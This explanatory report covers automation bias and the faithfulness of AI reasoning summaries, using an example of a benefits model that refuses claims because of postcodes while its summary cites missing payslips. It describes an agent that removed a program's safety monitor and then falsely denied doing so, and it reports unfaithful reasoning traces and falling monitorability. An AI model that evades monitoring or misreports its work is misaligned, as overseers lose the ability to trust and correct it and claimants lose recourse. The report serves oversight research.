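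Missing marks greatly increased missed cancers, but wrong marks did not increase false alarms. The tool had wrongly marked something in 14 cases without cancer, and readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without the tool and 39% with it. One likely reason for the difference is that readers can inspect a marked spot and reject it, while nothing draws their attention to an unmarked one. The absence of marks elsewhere may also have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have flagged. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only ten readers, who all worked without the tool first.

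Similarly, a caseworker can object to a bad reason that a reasoning summary includes, but she can't object to the use of the postcode if the summary leaves it out.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the tool (0.44 times a second compared with 0.47) and for slightly shorter periods (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56). These changes are small compared with the drop in detection, so the readers still looked but recognized less. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants similarly made errors even after opening information that showed the aid was wrong. A record that a caseworker opened the claimant's file is therefore weak evidence that she checked the decision.

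Experience gives some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
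| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But as Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes, the researchers didn't measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, rather than the full 60-point gap.

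Professional status alone may matter less than these figures suggest. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students when both received a mix of right and wrong AI feedback. Many of the radiographers may have been newly qualified, and everyone viewed the images on personal devices.

### Wrong advice from language models

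The aids in the older studies gave short messages, numbers or marks on an image. Language models give advice in prose, often with reasons, which is much closer to what a caseworker reads.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

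Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group given sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group where half the recommendations contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

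These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, physicians named the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is a large drop from 90.5%, but physicians still got most of these cases right.

The course did not make physicians immune to automation bias. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong recommendations are worse than none. Other evidence suggests they can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its starting level.

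More reasoning text may not undo the effect of a bad answer, just as Jabbour's heatmaps didn't. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased responses markedly reduced the benefit, and adding chain-of-thought text or further analysis didn't restore it.

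Physicians don't always defer to language models, however. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The physicians must have left much of its good advice unused.

A trial with real patients also found no sign of wholesale copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested whether a program could identify from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help. The program did hardly better than chance, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. Nobody planted errors in the chatbot's material, however, so the trial can't show what the physicians would have done with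 bad advice.

### Officials and selective adherence

Officials may also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe about a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. Their three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. In the second, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

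The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, so the support for selective adherence comes from members of the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to administer childcare benefits. Officials at another time or in another country might therefore behave more like the public. The experiments also don't show that officials resist wrong advice, since people can trust a machine no more than a human expert and still trust both too much.

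Selective adherence would make a lossy summary more dangerous in the benefits office. A caseworker who expects people from a certain district to submit incomplete claims may accept "two payslips are missing" without checking, and the claims she leaves unchecked would be those in which the postcode was most likely to have mattered.

### Visible evidence and hidden reasons

In nearly all of these experiments, participants had the evidence they needed to catch the error. The gauges were accurate, the cancers were visible in the mammograms, and the written cases contained enough information to reach a diagnosis. A caseworker deciding whether a claim deserves support is in the same position, because she has the form and the rules, so the findings on wrong advice apply to her fairly directly. Experience should help her catch errors, and time pressure will probably make it harder.

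She cannot, however, use the file to check why the model refused. It contains the postcode, but even a careful reading won't reveal that the postcode affected the decision. Training in how to assess claims therefore protects better against wrong decisions than against unfaithful summaries. If a refusal is also correct under the rules, even an excellent caseworker has no reason to doubt the summary's explanation.

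The effect sizes are less likely to transfer. The aid was wrong for 12% of Skitka's events, 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, and half the cases given to one group in Pakistan. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases the bias, because people become less able to detect its failures. A model that gets one claim in a hundred wrong would cause fewer bad decisions in total, but caseworkers might catch a smaller share of its errors than these experiments suggest.

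The effect of the prose itself on professionals is also uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but it found no study that had tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that studies of physicians and language models have mainly measured diagnostic accuracy and neglected how the explanations influenced decisions. To measure the effect of a reasoning summary, an experiment would have to give professionals the same wrong answers with and without a summary, and vary whether the summary mentioned the factor that caused the error.

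## What overseers see in deployed systems and what the law requires

Providers of commercial AI products decide how much evidence and reasoning overseers see, as researchers do for participants in experiments. People who oversee the same deployed model can see very different amounts of its reasoning.

### Who sees the trace and who sees a summary

| Reader | What the reader usually sees of the reasoning |
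| --- | --- |
| End users | A summary or nothing, depending on the product |
| Business customers and developers | A summary if they ask for it, but no readable trace |
| Developers supervising agents | The agent's own reports, the changes it made and any summaries |
| Outside evaluators | Raw traces in some cases, on terms the laboratory accepts |
| The laboratory's own monitors | The full trace |
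| Regulators | What they request in a particular case |

As a business customer, the benefits office can pass summaries to its caseworkers, but it can't read the reasoning trace behind a disputed refusal unless it runs an open-weight model itself.

Outside evaluators sometimes get raw chains of thought rather than summaries. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which the participating companies shared internal models and their raw chains of thought. Google DeepMind has written that it may give evaluators raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. In both cases, the company decides whether to grant access.

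The laboratories' own monitors, which are mostly other models, have the fullest access to model reasoning. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews tens of millions of interactions by OpenAI's internal coding agents, including their chains of thought. No staff could read that much, so people inside the company also depend on what a model picks out, but they can open the original when something looks wrong.

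*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, lets the AI Office order the companies it supervises to supply information or submit to an inspection. If a company refuses, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers seem broad enough to cover reasoning traces, but an official would have to know which trace to request, and the company would have to have kept it.

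### What the laboratories publish about their traces

Readers who can't see a reasoning trace might still want to know how far to trust traces in general. Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published on this question up to mid-October 2026. They scored 21 possible indicators for usefulness and practicality and chose five. The three companies received identical marks.

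| Indicator | What it covers | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside access | Whether qualified outsiders can read raw traces and learn the relevant facts about the model's design | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the trace, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the trace reflects the model's computation | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor | Partial |
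| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone | Full |

A mark of "partial" usually means that a company tested only one area, published the result outside its system card, or released summaries instead of raw data. Davies and Bearman argue that reporting all five measures is feasible because each has been reported by at least one company. This is generous, since no company reached full marks on four of the five. The companies also define the measures differently and rely on private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare or repeat the results.

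None of the five indicators covers how traces are summarized. A company could get full marks on all five even if its summarizer omitted the factor that drove the model's decision from half of the summaries its customers read. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have "raw, unsummarised" traces. That makes sense for evaluating a model, but the caseworker would still have only the summary.

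The disclosures do report problems with the traces themselves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and says the model can do many more tasks without written reasoning. The model is also substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its trace. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still considered its traces legible and informative. Anthropic's recent system cards show unfaithful thinking in every model tested, with some improvement in the more powerful ones.

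If that trend continues, summaries will become less informative even if summarizers improve. OpenAI published its findings about Astra and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that concern for reputation may not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

### How often people question an answer

Laboratories can measure their monitors, but it is harder to find out what ordinary users do with an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 98,007 real chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so they involve older models.

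The study paired each answer with the user's next message, and a language model sorted these messages into types. *Checking* means asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* means disputing the answer or offering a correction. *Accepting* means carrying on without visibly doing either. Users responded to a checkable claim or recommendation in 368,644 cases, and they checked or challenged it in 28.7% of them.

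Users varied widely around that average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were almost three times as likely to fall into this group as those about writing (14.0% compared with 5.2%).

The answers gave users little to check. About 32% appeared to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, because a small audit found that about a third of the detected phrases were not real appeals to authority. After correcting for this, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

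Some records also included the model's reasoning text. When it was included, users were 28% more likely to challenge an answer, relative to accepting it, after Biswas and Lin controlled for topic, length and model. Reading the reasoning may make people more critical, or models may write out more reasoning on questions they are likely to get wrong. The records also don't show whether users saw the text.

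The 28.7% also doesn't measure how often people use answers carefully. It excludes every answer that received no reply, and people often stop writing once they have what they need. A user who checked the answer elsewhere, found it correct and moved on would count as accepting it, just like one who never questioned it. The next message reveals a user's trust only if the user expresses it.

The transcripts also omit what users decided afterward. A caseworker might ask "Are you sure?", get a confident yes, and sign the refusal. The transcript would show her questioning the answer, although she relied on the model completely. Another might type "thanks" and then approve the claim against the model's advice. Biswas and Lin also didn't establish which answers were right, so their figures can't measure how often people accepted wrong ones.

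### An agent that denied what it had done

Asking a model to confirm its answer means relying on the same system that produced the answer. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a program's safety monitor while moving the program for a user inside the company. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agent told the user the work was done and didn't mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not.

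Someone who read only the agent's account would have concluded that the job was finished and the monitor was still in place. The first message gave no reason for doubt. The second gave a clear answer to the right question, so a careful reader who had asked it would have been more confident than a careless one.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent considered whether to preserve the monitoring and interpreted its coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The agent left this reasoning out of its report. A competent summary of the trace could have alerted the user. The case is evidence about an agent's own account of its work, not about how a separate summarizer would have handled the same trace.

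It is also a single case that came to light because something went wrong, so it can't show how often agents misreport what they did. OpenAI raised the possibility of what it calls "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A false denial misleads the user whether or not the model intended to deceive.

The user could open the files and check whether the monitor was there, but a caseworker at the benefits office can't find the influence of a postcode by opening the claim.

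OpenAI's report on the incident printed extracts from the agents' reasoning beside what it called "plain-language interpretations". Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI added these because the originals were hard to read. Readers of the report could compare the two, but customers who receive only a summary have no original to check it against.

The public knows about the case because OpenAI chose to publish it. After earlier incidents, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered them.

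### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law goes further, although its most relevant duties do not apply yet. The AI Act places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A model that assesses claims for housing support would normally fall under Annex III.

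Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Where applicable, these must describe what the system can do to help explain its output. The article doesn't mention reasoning traces or summaries. But if a provider offers summaries as a way to understand decisions, instructions that didn't warn of their known omissions would arguably be incomplete.

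Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, given how often trained professionals followed wrong advice in experiments. An on-screen warning might satisfy the wording without changing what the caseworker does.

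If a decision based on an Annex III system significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives them the right to demand an explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| Provision | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
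| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex I products | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86 | August 2, 2026 |

The European Union postponed the dates for Articles 13 and 14 in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

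The Act gives public authorities and their suppliers even longer to comply, until August 2, 2030, if their system is on the market before the new rules begin and its design doesn't change significantly after that.

The date when Article 86 takes effect is less certain than the table suggests. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the general date of August 2, 2026 applies. But the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk has been postponed to December 2027. A claimant who demanded an explanation today could cite the general date, and the office could answer that the law doesn't yet classify its system as high-risk.

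### Concise explanations of what actually happened

EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

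The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

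In the benefits office, these two requirements conflict. A 20,000-word trace is not concise, even if it contains a line about the postcode. The summary that mentions two missing payslips is concise and easy to understand, but it misdescribes what the model did.

The Court's suggestion would resolve the conflict in this case. The explanation "We would have approved the same claim from a richer district" is short, names a driving factor, and would let the claimant contest the decision, which is much of the purpose of the right. But the office could write it only because it had tested copies of the claim with different addresses. It could not have learned this from the summary or from a trace that left out the postcode. The conflict is harder to resolve when many factors each moved the decision a little.

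The Court was also dealing with a credit score, and somebody had presumably chosen its data and method of calculation. A language model has no comparable set of rules for the office to look up. The trace is the closest thing to a description of the procedure, and it may itself leave out what drove the answer.

The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. That works when the organisation making the decision holds the information. But the benefits office holds at most an encrypted trace that it can't read, so an authority that wanted the original reasoning would have to get it from the provider.

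This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the office might argue that it doesn't apply because a caseworker makes the decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in 2023, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The claimant's argument that the decision was automated would therefore be stronger if the caseworker signs nearly every refusal the model proposes.

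Article 86 has no such limit, since it covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system. But its wording is looser, and an honest caseworker could comply with it and still mislead the claimant. She could explain that the model recommended refusal and that she agreed because two payslips were missing. Her account of her own reasons would be true, but the claimant would not learn about the postcode.

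## How the faithfulness of a summary could be tested

The caseworker who told a claimant about two missing payslips could not have known that the summary had misled her. The benefits office could find out how often this happens by testing the model and its summarizer on claims where the office already knows what drove the decision. The test could have three stages, which would compare summaries with traces, check whether readers of a summary can predict the model's other decisions, and measure which decisions people accept. The complete test is a proposal, but researchers have run parts of it.

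| Stage | What researchers have run | What remains to run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One: the texts | Planted factors, comparing traces with final answers | The same comparison with summaries |
| Two: prediction | Predictions from explanations and from traces | Predictions from summaries |
| Three: people | Summaries, full traces and answers alone | Deliberately altered summaries and placebo text |

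### Stage one: what the summary keeps

Asking people or models to rate summaries would take less work, but raters can miss the main problem. For *R3* (2025), a paper on training models to score other models' answers, annotators gave 84 shortened reasoning traces an average of 2.8 out of 3 for faithfulness. Nobody had planted a factor, so the annotators couldn't know which sentences had affected the answer. A summary that left out only the postcode might have scored just as well.

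In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model score traces from 0 to 4 for *coverage*, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the answer. They checked the scorer by deleting steps from good traces, and the scores fell as expected. Five models' traces averaged between 95% and 99% of full marks. They scored internal traces, not the summaries that users see, but the same prompt could score summaries. However, a summary stating that the rules require payslips, that two are missing and that the claim therefore fails would get a high score because the argument is complete, even though the model refused the claim for a different reason.

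So the office needs claims with a known driving factor, and a model whose traces it can read, such as GPT-OSS or DeepSeek-R1. It writes two versions of a claim that differ only in the postcode and runs each version many times. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the time with the poorer postcode and 20% with the richer one. Some of the refusals in the first group would have happened anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, estimate the smallest share that the factor must have influenced:

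R = (rate with the factor − rate without it) ÷ rate with the factor.

Here R is (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 75%. The experiment can't identify which refusals make up the 75%. If the postcode appears as a reason in the traces for 45% of the refusals, it appears at most 60% as often as it should (45 ÷ 75).

The office can simplify the count by using only claims that the model almost never refuses with the richer postcode. If the model refuses none of 50 runs with that postcode, its true refusal rate there is probably below 6%, so nearly every refusal with the poorer postcode is due to the postcode. However, this selects claims on which the postcode has an unusually strong effect.

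The office also needs a factor that had no effect, to catch false reasons. Missing payslips would do if supplying them left the refusal rate unchanged. The absence of an effect is harder to establish. With 50 runs of each version and a refusal rate of 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points, and reducing it to 3.5 takes 1,000 runs of each. Even then, a factor can push some runs towards an answer and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged. For this kind of reason, Bürger and colleagues don't score false mentions at all. The office should treat its count of them as approximate.

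Next, a summarizer condenses each trace. The office should try several prompts, because the wording affects what the summary keeps. Bhambri and colleagues requested "key events and outcomes" in under 100 words, while *R3* requested the removal of redundant loops. For comparison, the office should also copy an excerpt as long as the summary from the end of each trace. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* uses a control like this to separate the effect of summarizing from the effect of having less text. If the excerpts contain the postcode as often as the summaries do, summarizing has not helped on this measure.

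Finally, a judge decides whether each text gives the postcode as a reason. Bürger and colleagues had their judge distinguish between facts that a trace never mentioned, facts it only restated and facts it used. Models often copy out all the details of a case before reasoning, so counting every mention would make the traces look much more faithful than they are.

The results for 1,000 invented refusals might look like this. In every one, the postcode changed the decision and the missing payslips didn't.

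| Where the factor appears as a reason | Postcode | Missing payslips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace and summary | 420 | 90 |
| Trace only | 180 | 30 |
| Summary only | 8 | 60 |
| Neither | 392 | 820 |

The trace mentions the postcode in 600 cases (60%), and the summarizer keeps 420 of those mentions (70%). A reader of the summaries sees the true factor in 42.8% of cases. Of the 572 summaries that omit it, 180 had a trace that included it, and the summarizer caused only those 180 omissions.

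The summaries also cite the payslips as a reason in 150 cases. The summarizer copied 90 of these false reasons from the trace and added the other 60 itself. If it received the claim form along with the trace, it may have inferred the reason from the form. If it saw only the trace, it more likely presented a passing mention of payslips as a reason, or the judge made a mistake.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) comes close to running this stage, with the model's visible answer in place of a summary. It covers 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models chose the wrong option that a hint pointed to. Words related to the hint appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. When the trace contained such words, the answer did too in about 37% of cases. The share of cases with such words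 only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Those figures are weak evidence of how well a summarizer would do, because an answer, unlike a summary, doesn't have to describe the reasoning behind it. Young's keywords also included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in a trace that never refers to the hint. But a study of summaries would need the same four-way count, and anyone with an open-weight model could repeat it.

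### Stage two: predicting the model's other decisions

Suppose a reader sees the refused claim and its summary, then predicts what the model will do once the two missing payslips are added. The summary that gives the missing payslips as the reason for refusal would lead the reader to expect approval. The model refuses again, so that summary has misled the reader about something that matters to the claimant.

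*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) developed this idea under the name *counterfactual simulatability*. A good explanation should be general enough to let people infer the model's answers to new inputs, and precise enough that those inferences are right. People may also decide that an explanation gives no basis for a prediction.

Precision alone is misleading, because readers can often predict a model's answer without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each reader predict the answer twice. The reader sees the original question, the model's answer to it and an altered question, and makes a prediction. The reader then predicts again with the model's explanation added. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

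NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If readers predict 70% of the benefits model's decisions without a summary and 79% with one, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A negative score means the summary made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each altered question was a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts, which avoids the unrealistic cases that invented changes can produce. Five models, some of them also among the 18, were the readers. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion using reasoning traces instead of explanations.

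But among the ten models whose figures the paper lists, all five readers predicted wrongly in 6% to 15% of cases after seeing the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

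The paper's most useful control for testing summaries replaced each of a model's explanations with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These outside explanations contained no information about how the first model had worked, yet they scored 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own. Any competent justification of the answer could therefore provide around nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points is real, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. A test of a summary's faithfulness therefore has to show that the summary does better than a post-hoc explanation, because doing better than no explanation would prove very little.

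The office could therefore give different groups of readers the summary, the full trace, a post-hoc explanation, the excerpt copied from the trace, or only the claim and the decision. The writer of the post-hoc explanation must not see the trace, because that would blur the comparison. Bhambri and colleagues included the trace in their prompt for explanations. They also told the model that its answer was correct, which would be false for half the cases in a test like this.

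*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) already uses the two-step procedure to compare kinds of explanation, so adding summaries would be a small change. Some altered claims should change the postcode, others the payslips, and others facts that nobody suspects, because readers would soon learn to look for the postcode if every altered claim changed it.

Nobody can perfectly predict a model whose answers to the same question vary randomly from run to run, so the highest achievable score is below 100%. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%. The model's measured score of 35.6% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

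AI readers cost less than human readers but are poor substitutes for them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well both could predict older models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised a weaker AI reader's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Among 28 people, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The AI reader's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time. Post-hoc explanations helped the AI readers slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did, which is another reason to include them.

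For calculations, the office may not need a reader. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) turns the arithmetic in a trace into a small program. It then changes one number in the question, runs the program with that number, and compares the result with the model's new answer. One question was about ducks that lay 16 eggs a day, of which the owner eats three, uses four for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model's steps were 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. With a price of $5, the same steps give 205, but the model answered 450, so it had not followed a consistent method.

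Hegde tested only LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model that solved 28% of the questions, and 45.5% of the traces with right answers also failed the check. A better model might behave more consistently. If the method were applied to summaries, it would immediately catch those that skip the calculation, a common fault, because there would be no program to run.

### Rerunning OpenAI's evaluations with summaries

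OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, in 24 settings, that could do part of this testing. A monitor, usually another model, tries to predict something about the behaviour of the model under test, and OpenAI compares how well the monitor predicts with and without the trace.

In an *intervention* evaluation, researchers change something in the model's situation, as with the planted postcode, and see whether a monitor can find out why the behaviour changed. To test summaries, researchers would give one monitor the trace and another the summary, and compare how often each identifies the postcode as the cause.

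A *process* evaluation uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list them, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. With summaries, this would show whether the summarizer preserves the model's method or replaces it with a more familiar one. The benefits office could run the same test on income calculations if its rules allowed two ways of averaging irregular pay.

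In *outcome-property* evaluations, the monitor uses the reasoning to predict something researchers can measure in the output, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. This type is the least suited to summaries, because a summary that only described the cheating code would let the monitor succeed without any information about the reasoning.

All three types need a baseline to deal with that, and OpenAI has one, a monitor that sees only the model's actions and final output. It did far worse than a monitor with the trace in almost every setting. Researchers could compare both with a monitor that sees the output plus a summary. If monitors caught 60% of cases from the output alone, 90% from the trace and 78% with the summary, the summary would have preserved 18 of the 30 points that the trace adds, or three fifths. The fraction would depend on the monitor, since Algaba and colleagues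 found that the value of summaries varied with the strength of the reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* recommends always reporting such results for a named class of monitor, along with the baseline and the kind of failure.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question while its trace was still in context, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitors did better when they read the reasoning behind the reply, and improved less when they saw only the reply. A provider could also summarize this reasoning and test whether customers learn more from that summary than from the original one. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on its models, because it requires the traces.

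### Stage three: which decisions people accept

The first two stages can show that a summary leaves out the postcode, but finding out whether a caseworker would have acted differently if it had been there requires an experiment on people, preferably caseworkers.

Participants would be in four groups, all of which would see the claim, the rules and the model's decision. One group would also see a faithful summary that names the postcode. Another would see the same summary altered to leave out the postcode and attribute the decision to the payslips. A third would see placebo text of similar length and style but without reasons, such as "I reviewed the details of this claim carefully and considered how the rules apply." The fourth group would see nothing more. In every group, half the decisions would be right under the rules and half wrong.

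The experiment needs correct decisions as much as wrong ones, because with only wrong decisions, anything that made people more suspicious would look like an improvement. A faithful summary could also lead a caseworker to overturn a correct refusal. For example, the model may refuse a claim because of the claimant's postcode when the claimant's income is also over the limit, and the caseworker may overturn the refusal because she objects to the reason. With both kinds of decision, researchers can calculate d′ and tell whether caseworkers have become better at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones or just more distrustful.

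If people accept as many wrong decisions with the faithful summary as with the altered one, a better summarizer won't protect claimants, and the office should spend its money elsewhere. If acceptance is higher with the placebo than with no text, the mere presence of a summary is persuasive. If people accept more wrong decisions with the altered summary than with the placebo, plausible false reasons are more harmful than empty ones.

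Fernandes and colleagues compared summaries with answers alone, and the smaller experiment on false trust counted right and wrong answers separately. Neither study included altered summaries or a placebo.

### How many people it would take

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong decisions with the altered summary, and the office wants to be able to detect a fall to 40% with the faithful one. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for the number of judgments in each group is

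n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.40, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 384 judgments per group.

If each person judged one wrong decision, the test would need 384 people per group. Showing each person several wrong decisions reduces the number of people needed, but one person's judgments tend to be similar, because some people accept nearly everything and others check nearly everything. If each person judges m wrong decisions and the correlation between those judgments is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four wrong decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3. The office then needs 384 × 1.3 ≈ 499 judgments per group, or about 125 people per group and 500 in all.

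| Fall in acceptance of wrong decisions | People per group, correlation 0.1 | People per group, correlation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 50% to 30% | 30 | 43 |
| From 50% to 40% | 125 | 183 |
| From 50% to 45% | 508 | 742 |

With 25 people per group, the experiment on false trust could reliably detect only a difference of a little over 20 points.

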